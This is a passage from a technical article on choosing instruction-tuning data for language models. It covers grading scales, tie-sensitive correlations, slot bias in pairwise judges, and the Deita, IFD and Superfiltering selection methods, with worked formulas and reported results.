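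Some of those scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48, are ones nobody would choose, and they produced many of the largest movements. But switching between ordinary scales also had an effect. Going from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 24% of the grades by more than 10 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. A shift that raises or lowers all grades together can greatly change which examples a researcher selects by keeping everything above a fixed grade. It doesn't affect a selection of the top tenth, because the order stays the same.

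### A correlation that hides the ties

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its grades with a trusted ranking. A common choice is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of answers. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and n₀ the number of all pairs. The two usual versions are

τₐ = (C − D) / n₀

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

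where n₁ counts the pairs that the judge ties and n₂ those that the reference ties. The second version makes the denominator smaller when there are ties, so it penalizes a judge less for declining to choose.

Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers, which the reference ranks a, then b, then c. The judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two pairs correctly (a over c, and b over c) but ties a with b, so Kendall's τₐ is 2/3. For τ_b, the denominator is √(2 × 3), or about 2.45, which gives about 0.82. Someone using these verdicts to pick the best answer would have to choose between a and b at random, and so would get a only half the time, even though 0.82 looks like strong agreement.

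The same thing happened in Gondara and colleagues' data. With DeepSeek as the judge, the accept-or-reject format had the highest τ_b of the five formats, 0.548, but the lowest τₐ, 0.222. The scale from 0 to 100 had a τ_b of 0.515 and a τₐ of 0.384. A researcher who relied on τ_b would have chosen the format that leaves the most to chance. Gondara and colleagues recommend using τₐ instead, or counting how often the judge's top answer matches the reference's.

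### Slot bias in comparisons

Comparing answers directly produces fewer ties when every answer meets every other, but it brings in another error. Many judges favor whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second. To measure this slot bias, Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 answers with a fixed answer in both orders. They scored each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Write q for the judge's average preference for the candidate over the fixed answer and b for its preference for the first slot. Then

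candidate first: v₁ = q + b

candidate second: v₂ = −q + b

Half the sum of the two is b, and half their difference is q. DeepSeek and Qwen both had a b of −0.33, a mild preference for the second slot. Nemotron had a b of +0.89, a preference for the first slot that was far larger than its q of −0.07.

A simpler check gave the same result. About 4,000 of the comparisons paired an answer with itself, so the judge should have called a tie. DeepSeek did so 96% of the time and Qwen almost always, but Nemotron did so only 42% of the time.

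Slot bias can decide which answers end up in the training set. In the all-pairs format, the judge compared each pair once, and the answer listed earlier always took the first slot. Listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, so when an instruction had four answers, the one listed last should have ranked highest about 25% of the time. With DeepSeek as judge, it did so 44.6% of the time, and with Nemotron, the answer listed first won 67.5% of the time. This bias probably explains why the all-pairs format agreed with GPT-4 less often than the 0–100 scores did, although it had far more levels.

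The remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels b in the equations above. *QuRating* (2024), a method for selecting pretraining text, did this with GPT-3.5. Asking in both orders doubles the number of questions. Four answers make six pairs and so take twelve questions, while grading each answer separately takes four.

### Training on data from each format

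Gondara and colleagues then trained student models on the answers each format selected when DeepSeek was the judge. They kept the highest-scoring answer to each instruction, then took the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those 4,000 answers. They also trained students on random sets of the same sizes, on sets of the longest answers, and on the whole pool. With three training runs for each set, they trained 66 students, all based on the small model Qwen3-4B. Four other judges compared the students' answers to 300 new instructions with the answers GPT-4 had graded highest.

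With half of the answers kept, students trained on data selected with the 1–5, 0–100 and fixed-comparison formats had clearly higher win rates than the random baseline, by about 4 to 11 points, according to all four judges. At 25%, the 1–5 and 0–100 formats still had a clear advantage according to three of the four judges. At 10%, no format had an advantage that three judges agreed on. A stricter cut should pick better answers, but 400 examples may be too few for the difference to show, or the judge may be unable to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

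Length does not seem to explain the gains. Students trained on selected data wrote answers averaging 1,044 to 1,257 characters, compared with 1,072 to 1,113 for the random baseline, and used markdown (headings, bullets, bold text) slightly more often. When Gondara and colleagues adjusted for length and markdown, every difference in win rate between selected and random data changed by less than two percentage points. The 1–5 format also beat the longest-answers baseline at 50% when scored by three of the four judges, though the comparison is not quite fair because a limit on training length cut off up to a quarter of the longest answers.

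This is good evidence that judges do more than pick long, heavily formatted answers. It doesn't settle whether the students became more correct. Language models did all the judging without an answer key, and the adjustment would not remove a preference they share with DeepSeek for some other feature, such as a confident tone. One of the four judges was a DeepSeek model, but the judges from Google and xAI found similar gains, and Olmo 3 7B found the smallest.

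Gondara and colleagues recommend a rating from 1 to 5 or a score from 0 to 100 over a plain accept or reject, though no format was clearly best. Accept or reject did worse than the 1–5 rating in all 12 combinations of judge and fraction of data kept, which is consistent with its many ties, but the gaps were small. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points, so it could have missed a smaller real difference between formats.

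The similar results are surprising because the judge chose very different examples under each format. At a keep fraction of 10%, the examples chosen under both of two formats made up on average just 2% of those chosen under either. At 25% and 50%, the overlap was 6% and 15%. Two random draws under the same rules would overlap by roughly 1%, 3% and 7%, so the overlap was only about twice what chance would produce, even though the same judge saw the same answers. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool are good enough. If so, most of the benefit comes from leaving out poor answers, and the exact order of the good ones matters little.

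The study uses one pool, one student model and one judge for the training data, all in English. Its reference grades come from GPT-4, not people. The number of ties also depends on taking the judge's most likely reply as the grade. A researcher with access to the judge's probabilities could calculate an expected grade instead. If the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the expected grade is 4.4. Ties mostly disappear with this method, even on a short scale.

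### One grade or several narrow ones

Another way to get finer grades is to ask several specific questions and average the replies. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, had GPT-4 write 50 rules for judging data for a given task. They had Llama 3 8B score a sample of texts under each rule, then picked ten rules whose scores were only weakly correlated. A text's grade was the average of its ten scores. They avoided correlated rules because five versions of "is it detailed?" would count detail five times.

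They selected 20,000 texts out of a million in this way and trained models for four subjects. The ten rules did better than a single overall grade in every subject: 53.5 against 51.1 on classifying film reviews, 31.6 against 29.2 on medicine, 40.8 against 38.9 on math, and 48.6 against 45.9 on code. But four general rules taken from *QuRating* did worse than the single grade in every subject, so using several rules helps only if they suit the task.

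The texts were ordinary web pages rather than instructions with answers, so the result may not carry over to instruction tuning. The selection also favored high grades only weakly. Li, Gao and colleagues drew texts at random with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the grade between 0 and 1, so a text with a perfect grade was at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the worst one. It is a little hard to see how such a weak preference could produce these gains, and a test with a stricter cutoff would strengthen the case.

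### What model developers do

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives one of the more detailed industrial recipes, which grades training examples in two ways. A reward model scored each example, and the top quarter counted as high quality. A version of Llama 3 also rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and "tone/presentation", and coding examples on a two-point scale for bugs and for fit with what the user wanted. Only examples that got Llama 3's maximum rating counted as high quality by this second method.

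The two methods often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either one marked it as high quality, because this found the most good examples in an internal test. This rule also lets through whatever either grader favors. Requiring both to agree would have removed more of each grader's peculiarities, but also more good data. Except for coding examples, Meta's prompt openly made tone and presentation part of the grade, so a particular tone in the kept examples would be intended rather than a hidden bias.

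More recent open recipes vary in how much they rely on grades. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) lists no general quality grade among the filters for its reasoning model's instruction-tuning data, about 2.3 million examples. The institute removed examples with unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other companies' models. For code, it generated up to 16 answers per problem and ran them against test cases that GPT-4.1 had written. For instructions with explicit constraints, such as a required format, programs checked whether the answer complied. These checks can be wrong when a test case is wrong, but they don't favor one prose style over another.

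The developers chose among whole datasets by training on them. They started with a base of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and tested each resulting model. Adding a collection of verified problems called SYNTHETIC-2 raised the average over nine tests from 39.2 to 47.3, and replacing the base's coding data with another company's lowered the average to 34.5. This method measures training value directly and is feasible for a dozen sources. Only one of the nine tests, AlpacaEval, depends on a judge's preferences.

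The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to write the answers in its instruction-tuning data, then filtered the data in three stages. The last stage checked the quality of the reasoning and the final answer. For an earlier phase of training, the developers had found that some older synthetic examples had unclear questions or incomplete answers. They had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the questions and answers instead of grading them and discarding the worst.

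Rewriting keeps examples that a threshold would throw away, but it gives them all one model's style. This is also true, to a lesser degree, of Olmo 3's data, where two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. In pools like these, the choice of model to write the answers probably affects the student's style more than later grading does, because a judge can only select from the styles already in the pool.

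## Training a cheaper scorer from a judge's rankings: Deita

In AlpaGasus, ChatGPT used so few distinct grades that a threshold could barely separate a good answer from a slightly better one. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) get finer grades while paying for far fewer of them. Their method, Deita, has ChatGPT compare several versions of the same text side by side, then trains a scorer on the results to grade the whole pool.

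One likely reason for the bunching is that a judge grading one text at a time has nothing to compare it with. Liu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a birthday wish for an animal lover, which ChatGPT had rewritten several times to add requirements. When ChatGPT graded four versions separately for complexity, on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave them 8, 8, 7 and 8. When it graded the versions together, the same four scored 1, 2, 4 and 6.

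### Making versions to rank

Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 random examples from Alpaca as seeds. ChatGPT rewrote each seed's instruction five times using WizardLM's prompts, which made six versions including the original. Separately, it rewrote each seed's answer five times, with prompts to make the answer more helpful, relevant, in-depth, creative or detailed. Each rewrite could add only 10 to 20 words.

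ChatGPT then scored all six versions together from 1 to 5, or gave a 6 if an instruction was too complex for it to answer or an answer needed no improvement. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train two scorers, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The complexity scorer reads only the instruction, while the quality scorer also reads the answer.

Five rewrites and one ranking per seed come to about 12,000 requests to ChatGPT for each scorer. Liu and colleagues ruled out grading every example in the larger of their two pools because of the cost, since it would have taken about 306,000 requests for each trait.

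The scorers are trained on a different task from the one they are later used for. ChatGPT's scores rank versions of one answer against each other, so a 5 for a recipe means only that it ranked above the other versions of that recipe. In selection, the scorer has to compare a recipe with a proof. Its training answers were also developed from Alpaca's short ones, while many answers in the pool are several times longer. Only training a student model can show whether the scores carry over to selection.

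### The selection algorithm

For a conversation x with several turns, let c be the complexity score of a turn and q its quality score. The overall score is

s(x) = Σ c · q, summed over the turns

A single-turn example has just one product. The algorithm sorts the pool by s from highest to lowest, then goes down the list, keeping each example unless it is too similar to one already kept. It stops when it has the number of examples the researcher asked for.

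To measure similarity, Liu and colleagues turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers from inside the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and is 1 when they point in the same direction. An example stays if its similarity to its nearest neighbor in the kept set is below τ = 0.9.

That last rule is an interpretation, because the printed versions of the paper conflict. They call d a cosine distance, which would be 1 minus the similarity. The first version keeps an example if d > τ in its text but if d < τ in its algorithm, and the later version has d < τ in both. Taken literally, the later rule would keep examples that are close to ones already chosen, when the purpose is to select diverse examples.

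Later users have had to choose an interpretation. *MIG*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from AlpaGasus's, raised the threshold to 0.95 for one pool because 0.9 left too few examples, which fits a maximum similarity. *DeitaFiltering*, a ready-made version of this step from the data-tool maker Argilla, instead keeps an example by default if its distance is above 0.9, which means a similarity below 0.1 and is extremely strict. Argilla's own walkthrough, *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, sets the distance threshold to 0.04, equivalent to a similarity of 0.96. Anyone reusing the method should check which quantity their software computes.

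Here is the procedure on five invented examples, with room for three:

| Example | Complexity × quality | Score | Highest similarity to a kept example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan a week of vegetarian dinners | 4 × 5 | 20 | None kept yet | Keep |
| B. Plan seven meat-free dinners | 4 × 4.5 | 18 | 0.96, with A | Skip |
| C. Two-turn chat about a cover letter | 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 | 17 | 0.55, with A | Keep |
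| D. Explain why tides occur | 3 × 5 | 15 | 0.62, with C | Keep |
| E. Name the capital of Tanzania | 1 × 2 | 2 | Not checked | Not reached |

The correct answer "Dodoma" was unlikely to be selected because the instruction is simple and the answer is short. The chat's two turns score 9 and 8, for a total of 17, so it ranks above the explanation of tides, which scores 15. With room for only two examples, the algorithm would have kept the chat and dropped the explanation of tides.

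Summing over turns gives long conversations a large advantage. A single turn can score at most about 36 (6 × 6), while a ten-turn conversation that scores only 2 × 2 on every turn totals 40. Averaging over turns would remove the advantage, but it would also stop rewarding conversations for having more to learn from.

### Six thousand examples from two pools

Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method separately. Their strong pool combined 306,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM. Their weak pool had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each pool, they selected 6,000 examples, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, and tested it on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

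| How the answers were chosen | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Direct ChatGPT grades, from 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Quality scorer, from 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Direct grading, in the style of AlpaGasus, did worse than random selection on both pools. Liu and colleagues applied it to only 50,000 examples, so it should be compared with the quality scorer on the same number. The scorer still beat direct grading by 0.24 and 0.85 points, so ranking versions side by side produced more useful scores. But on 50,000 examples from the strong pool, the scorer was no better than random selection. It did better there only when it could choose from all 306,000 examples, keeping 2% of them instead of 12%. The scorer is cheap enough to run on the whole pool, which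 makes this stricter selection possible and may matter as much as the finer grades.

On the weak pool, the trained scorer gained 0.74 points over random selection, barely more than the 0.72 gained by choosing the longest answers. Much of both gains may come from avoiding FLAN's very short answers. On the strong pool, which has fewer such answers, the scorer gained 0.35 points and choosing by length gained 0.10. The two methods may have chosen different examples, but the weak-pool results give no reason to prefer a 7-billion-parameter scorer to sorting by length.

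*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) also found length hard to beat. Of the methods it compared, clustering examples by topic and then selecting from each cluster by token length generally gave the best results.

The complexity scorer did about as well as the quality scorer, with 6.27 on the strong pool and 5.57 on the weak one. Choosing the longest instructions did not work, scoring 5.89 and 4.00, so the complexity scorer measured more than instruction length. IFD, the difficulty score, reached 5.91 and 2.46. Selecting the answers with the highest perplexity under the pretrained model did worse still, at 4.06 and 1.89. Liu and colleagues found that these answers were typically very short.

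Deita's complexity scorer is not given the answer, so this part of the score cannot directly reward long answers. It may still select them indirectly, because a demanding instruction usually gets a longer reply.

To test diversity, Liu and colleagues first narrowed each pool to examples with similar complexity and quality scores. Selecting at random from these gave 5.82 and 4.34, while adding the similarity filter gave 6.17 and 4.68, slightly better than a method that looks for new topic tags. With LLaMA's embeddings, the filter worked at thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9, but with embeddings from a model built for comparing sentences, results dropped as the threshold changed.

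### The finished models

With both scorers and the filter combined, 6,000 examples from the strong pool brought the LLaMA student to 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. The best-known results come from Mistral-7B, a newer pretrained model:

| Model based on Mistral-7B | Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10,000 examples | 5.89 | 56.90% |
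| Deita | 6,000 examples | 7.22 | 80.78% |
| Deita | 10,000 examples | 7.32 | 81.67% |
| Deita + DPO | 6,000 examples and 10,000 pairs | 7.55 | 90.06% |
| Zephyr-beta | 200,000 examples and 60,000 pairs | 7.34 | 90.60% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a second stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the pairs came from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's grades shaped that stage too.

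The gain of 1.4 points over random selection probably overstates the benefit of Deita's selection. Mistral-7B is a stronger base model than the first LLaMA, yet its random baseline scored lower than LLaMA's with the same number of examples (5.89 against 6.03), and much lower on AlpacaEval (56.90% against 71.52%). Something other than the choice of data may have lowered the Mistral baseline's scores.

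Liu and colleagues also ran four multiple-choice tests that involve no judge. With 10,000 examples, the average rose from 60.14 to 64.27 for the first LLaMA and from 61.32 to 62.71 for LLaMA-2. Most of the first gain comes from MMLU, which rose from 47.35 to 60.60. That increase is hard to believe, because no other model built on the first LLaMA in the comparison reached 53, and the LLaMA-2 student gained only 0.11 on MMLU from the same selected data. Mistral's average rose from 61.72 with 10,000 random examples to 64.94 with 6,000 selected ones, with a more plausible gain of three points on MMLU.

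People favored Deita less strongly than GPT-4 did. Four of the researchers' colleagues compared the LLaMA students on 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred Deita's answer on 34 prompts and the random baseline's on 23, and called the other 43 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

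### Does the scorer learn to like detail?

The way Liu and colleagues made the training data gives good reason to think so. An average Alpaca answer is about 50 words long. Five rewrites that each add 10 to 20 words would make it two or three times as long. The later versions would also be deeper and more detailed, because the prompts ask for that. ChatGPT then ranks the versions using a prompt that lists "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among its criteria. A scorer that learned only to recognize fuller answers would predict many of these rankings well.

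Accuracy is also on the list, but none of the rewriting prompts includes an instruction to correct mistakes. If the original answer is wrong, the five longer versions will probably repeat the error. The versions differ in accuracy mostly by accident, so the scorer is trained on few pairs that differ only in accuracy and far more that contrast a plain answer with an elaborate one.

In two sets of scored answers in Liu and colleagues' paper, ChatGPT gave every version 4.5 when it graded them one at a time. In one set, the instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. The 28-word version, which just gives a title, scored 2 in the ranking. The version that scored 5 runs to about 125 words. It calls the book "a must-read" and mentions its key players and their ideologies without naming the players or the movement. The book's title also loses its first half partway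 through the rewrites, so at least one version gets it wrong, but the scores kept rising.

The other instruction asks for three new lines for a poem. The original answer gives three lines and scored 2. ChatGPT gave its highest score, 5, to a version with nine lines, the only one that ignored the instruction. But length doesn't explain all of these scores, since the versions that scored 3 and 4 are about equally long.

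Two printed cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and Argilla's walkthrough contains a counterexample. ChatGPT scored three answers about staying healthy, giving a 5 to one of 26 words and a 4 to one of 30. The third answer got a 2, but its problem was missing content, since it was a single sentence that promised strategies and listed none.

Shorter answers could rank lower in large part because they leave out content. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six language-model judges grade answers against a list of required points. Among answers to the same question, the median correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. But two groups of answer sheets had almost identical average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, even though one group was 2.3 times as long as the other. Within a question, longer answers tended to cover more of the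 required points, and the judges were grading that coverage.

Deita's ranking also compares answers to a single question, so some of the detail it rewards is surely useful. But its prompt has no list of required points. It asks for detail for its own sake, so a judge following it has no clear reason to mark down a paragraph of empty praise for a book. The quality scorer very likely has a built-in preference for detail, but it is unknown how large that preference is and how much of it is strictly a preference for length.

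### How the scorers have fared since

Deita's scorers are still in use. The research group hkust-nlp's *Deita* page lists more than 20,000 downloads for each. When *MIG* compared several quality scores within its selection method, Deita's scores worked better than tag counts, IFD or giving every example the same score, on tests with and without a judge.

*MIG* also compared Deita's full method with random selection. It used the released set of 6,000 examples for the original strong pool and selected 50,000 from each of two larger public pools. The first pair of columns shows average scores on three tests graded by a model, and the second shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, code, math and instruction-following that need no judge.

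| Pool and student | Judge: random | Judge: Deita | No judge: random | No judge: Deita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original strong pool, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.94 | 31.60 | 49.69 | 48.70 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.99 | 36.80 | 55.69 | 57.36 |
| Tulu 3, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.36 | 39.50 | 64.25 | 66.15 |
| Tulu 3, Mistral-7B | 37.21 | 39.39 | 59.81 | 56.00 |
| Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.11 | 41.09 | 73.53 | 75.14 |

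(For the last random baseline, *MIG* prints an average of 75.53, but the six scores it lists average 73.53.)

If Deita selected only for style, its students would improve on tests scored by a judge but not on other tests. That happened on the original strong pool, where the student gained 1.66 points on judged tests and lost 0.99 on the others. It also happened with Mistral, but there the loss comes from one coding test, on which the score fell from 42.07 to 11.59. Two other selection methods led to a similar drop on that test, so the cause may not be specific to Deita. In the other three comparisons, Deita's students beat the random baseline by 1.6 to 1.9 points on tests without a judge. The scorers therefore seem to select for useful qualities besides style in many pools.

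*MIG* hypothesizes that scores like Deita's are biased toward long samples with many turns, which help with chat, and against math and code samples, which usually have a single turn. Deita's sum over turns would have this effect, but *MIG* does not measure the bias.

Longer answers can also be better training data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) trained models on more than 120 datasets and found that a dataset's average answer length correlated at 0.81 with the models' results in math, where long answers usually show more reasoning. For code, the correlation was −0.29. A scorer that favors detail could therefore select data that improves a model's math but worsens its code.

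No one appears to have published the answer lengths in Deita's sets of 6,000 and 10,000 examples, though both are free to download and counting would take minutes. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports average answer lengths of 115 to 317 tokens for subsets chosen by several other methods. For Deita, averages per turn as well as per example would help distinguish long answers from long conversations.

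To check Deita's quality scorer, a researcher can plot its scores against text length, as *MIRA* (2026) does for several data-scoring methods. The plot would show where scores rise or fall with length, but it would still mix length with content, so the researcher should also score matched answers to a question about Tanzania's capital: one sentence that names Dodoma, a paragraph that pads out the same fact, and a confident paragraph that names Dar es Salaam. If the wrong paragraph scores higher than the correct sentence, the scorer is favoring detail over accuracy.

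## Ranking examples by difficulty instead of quality

One way to keep a judge's preferences out of the data is to select examples without a judge. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks examples by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score computed from a language model's prediction losses. The model assigns a probability to each token of an existing answer, once with the instruction in its prompt and once without, but does not grade the answer.

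### The ratio

For an instruction Q and an answer A with N tokens a₁ to a_N, the two losses are

L(A|Q) = −(1/N) Σ log P(aᵢ | Q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

L(A) = −(1/N) Σ log P(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

and the score is

IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

The first loss is the usual training loss, averaged over the answer's tokens. Li and colleagues divide it by the second because some answers, such as poems, are hard to predict whatever the instruction. A low ratio means the instruction made the answer much easier to predict, so the model can probably follow that instruction already. A ratio just under 1 means the instruction hardly helped, which they take as a sign that the model has something to learn. A ratio above 1 means the instruction made the answer harder to predict, so they assume the two don't match and discard the pair.

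Here are three examples with invented losses:

| Instruction | Answer | L(A\|Q) | L(A) | IFD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Tanzania? | "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Ranks low |
| Write a story about a fishing village | A 300-word story | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Ranks high |
| Translate "good morning" into Swahili | A bread recipe | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | Discard |

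The question about Tanzania nearly determines its answer. Thousands of stories would fit the second instruction, so knowing the instruction makes the next word of this story only a little easier to guess.

### From scores to a training set

A raw pretrained model may not treat an instruction as something to follow, so Li and colleagues first train it briefly. They group the pool's instructions into 100 clusters by meaning, draw 10 examples from each, and train the model on these 1,000 for one pass. This model then scores the whole pool. The researchers discard examples that score above 1 and train the original pretrained model on the top 5% or 10% of the pool.

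The first step was flexible. Most of the benefit came with 300 examples, and 1,000 random ones worked nearly as well as the clustered set. For LLaMA 2, the researchers skipped the step and scored the pool with the pretrained model. But too much training before scoring hurt the results. When the finished Alpaca model scored the pool, the resulting students were no better than Alpaca.

### Better-liked answers, lower MMLU scores

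Trained on 5% of Alpaca's examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student scored 34.74 on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.46 for the official Alpaca model. On MMLU, the student scored 36.51, below the official model's 41.73. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and by majority vote the student won 49, tied 25 and lost 26.

The WizardLM pool gave weaker results. Training on the selected 10% instead of the full pool lowered the AlpacaEval score slightly, from 61.99 to 61.44, and the MMLU score from 37.75 to 33.08. People preferred the model trained on the selected data on 37 prompts and the model trained on the full pool on 31.

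Li and colleagues also trained students on 5% of Alpaca chosen in other ways, and the results help explain the drop in MMLU. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column shows how people judged the high-IFD student against the student in that row.

| Training data | MMLU | ARC | High-IFD student's wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 41.73 | 42.65 | 49, 25, 26 |
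| Highest IFD, 5% | 36.51 | 53.92 | – |
| Random 5% | 32.90 | 53.52 | 58, 23, 19 |
| Lowest IFD, 5% | 34.83 | 53.92 | 87, 8, 5 |
| Highest L(A\|Q), 5% | 35.41 | 51.45 | 76, 15, 9 |

The random baseline lost even more on MMLU, so the drop probably came from using less data, and choosing by IFD recovered some of it. But the students trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores, and those trained on the examples with the highest losses, also beat the random baseline on MMLU. Each method has only one score, so the differences may be mostly noise.

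In the most informative comparison, between high and low IFD, people preferred the high-IFD student 87 times to 5, yet the two students had identical ARC scores and were less than two points apart on MMLU. The ranking greatly affected how much people liked the answers but had little effect on the models' knowledge.

The loss on MMLU also doesn't appear in every experiment. It shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on 10% of Alpaca, and the 13-billion-parameter version gained 1.6 points from training on 5%. In *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025), the newer Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.77 after training on a full pool of 52,000 examples, 61.37 on a random 5% and 62.88 on the top 5% by IFD. A stronger pretrained model probably has less to learn from such a pool and more existing ability that training on it could damage.

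### GPT-2 as the scorer

Scoring 52,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter model takes hours. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by mostly the same team, instead used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, without training it first. Selecting data from Alpaca took 8 minutes with GPT-2, compared with 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B.

GPT-2's ranking of the pool had a correlation of 0.68 with LLaMA2-7B's. The two rankings agreed less on the top examples, which are the ones selected. Only 28% of GPT-2's top 5% were also in LLaMA2-7B's top 5%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

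To compare students, the researchers used a winning score:

winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

A score of 1 means that a student did as well as one trained on all of Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge. Students trained on 5% of the data scored 1.133 when GPT-2 chose the examples, 1.303 when LLaMA2-7B chose its own, and 0.936 when the examples were chosen at random. In direct comparisons, students trained on GPT-2's selections also beat students trained on the examples ChatGPT graded highest, narrowly at 5% and clearly at 10%.

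GPT-2 is far too weak to check whether most of these answers are right. If its scores improve a student, they must do so through features a weak model can detect, such as the kind of task, the length of the answer and how closely the answer fits the task. The gain also depends on the pool of examples. On Alpaca, people preferred the student trained on 5% of the data to the one trained on all of it by 50 to 32. The margin was only 49 to 46 on Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same instructions with answers from GPT-4.

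*Superfiltering* also changed the formula. It divides perplexities, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the score becomes

IFD = exp(L(A|Q) − L(A))

The cutoff at 1 removes the same examples as before, but the order of the rest can change. The 2023 paper scores a poem about an unseen force, with losses of 3.337 and 3.970, and the opening line of *Pride and Prejudice*, given in reply to a request for a quote from the book, with losses of 0.026 and 0.497. Dividing the losses gives 0.84 for the poem and 0.05 for the quotation. (The paper prints 0.928 for the poem, which doesn't match its losses.) The perplexity version gives 0.53 for the poem and 0.62 for the quotation, so the quotation now ranks higher, even though Li and colleagues present it as an example to leave out and the poem as one to keep.

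### Why long answers rank high

The instruction's total help to the model is G = log P(A|Q) − log P(A). Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information, and Li and colleagues point out its connection to IFD. Substituting it into the original ratio gives

IFD = 1 − G / (N · L(A))

The denominator grows with the length of the answer, while G often grows much more slowly, because an instruction helps most in the first sentence or two. After that, the answer's earlier text shows what it is about. If G is 20 and L(A) is 2, a 20-token answer scores 0.5 and a 200-token answer scores 0.95. The perplexity version, which equals exp(−G/N), also tends to rise with length.

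Fu and colleagues measured part of this effect by using GPT-2 to score each answer token in Alpaca-GPT4. The instruction changed the log-probability of about 22% of the tokens by 0.01 or less. For example, after the words "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model assigns a high probability to "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. If the instruction raised the log-probability of every token in an answer by only 0.01, the answer would score 0.99, close to the top of the ranking, even though the instruction had barely affected it.

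The examples that Li and colleagues print from each end of the Alpaca ranking fit this pattern. The shortest of the eight answers from the top 5% has nearly 90 words, while the longest of the 13 from the bottom 5% has 21. The most common request is to write a story in the top 5% and to rewrite a sentence in the bottom 5%. *ProDS* (2025), which presents a rival selection method, also plots longer answers for IFD's top 5% of Alpaca than for its own selection.

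Long answers may simply be good training data, so the useful comparison is with a student trained on the longest ones. Fu and colleagues made it with 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, averaging eight tests:

| Student | Random | Longest answers | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.99 | 46.82 | 46.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.70 | 56.88 | 56.81 |

Selecting by IFD and selecting by length worked about equally well. IFD was slightly ahead on the six tests without a judge, and length was ahead on the two judged tests, even though both adjust for answer length. Nearly all of Qwen's gain over random selection comes from the math problems in GSM8K, where the student trained on random examples scored 33, the one trained on the longest answers 85, and the one trained on IFD's selection 87. The random student probably scored low because short training answers taught it to reply without writing out the steps. It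 is unlikely to have forgotten its arithmetic after 2,600 examples.

Students trained on IFD-selected data also seem to write longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) trained students on 10% of WizardLM, selected by IFD. Compared with training on the full dataset, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's raw win rate from 6.02 to 6.34 but lowered its length-controlled rate from 14.75 to 12.82. Mistral-7B's raw rate also rose while its length-controlled rate fell. On Alpaca-GPT4, however, both of Llama's rates rose, so length doesn't explain all of the gains.

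### Informative, unusual or wrong

IFD uses no judge, so it doesn't directly reward a confident tone or any model's prose. It ranks answers higher when the scoring model could not easily have predicted them from the instruction. Such an answer may contain something worth learning, but it may also be one of many equally good replies, drift from the question, or be false.

A false answer can score higher than a true one. If a model has learned that Dodoma is Tanzania's capital, asking for the capital raises the probability of "Dodoma" more than that of "Dar es Salaam". The wrong answer then has a higher L(A|Q) and looks more difficult. A model that had learned that the capital is Dar es Salaam would rank the two answers the other way around. Selecting for surprise may also favor facts the student model hasn't learned, and training on those can make it more likely to fabricate.

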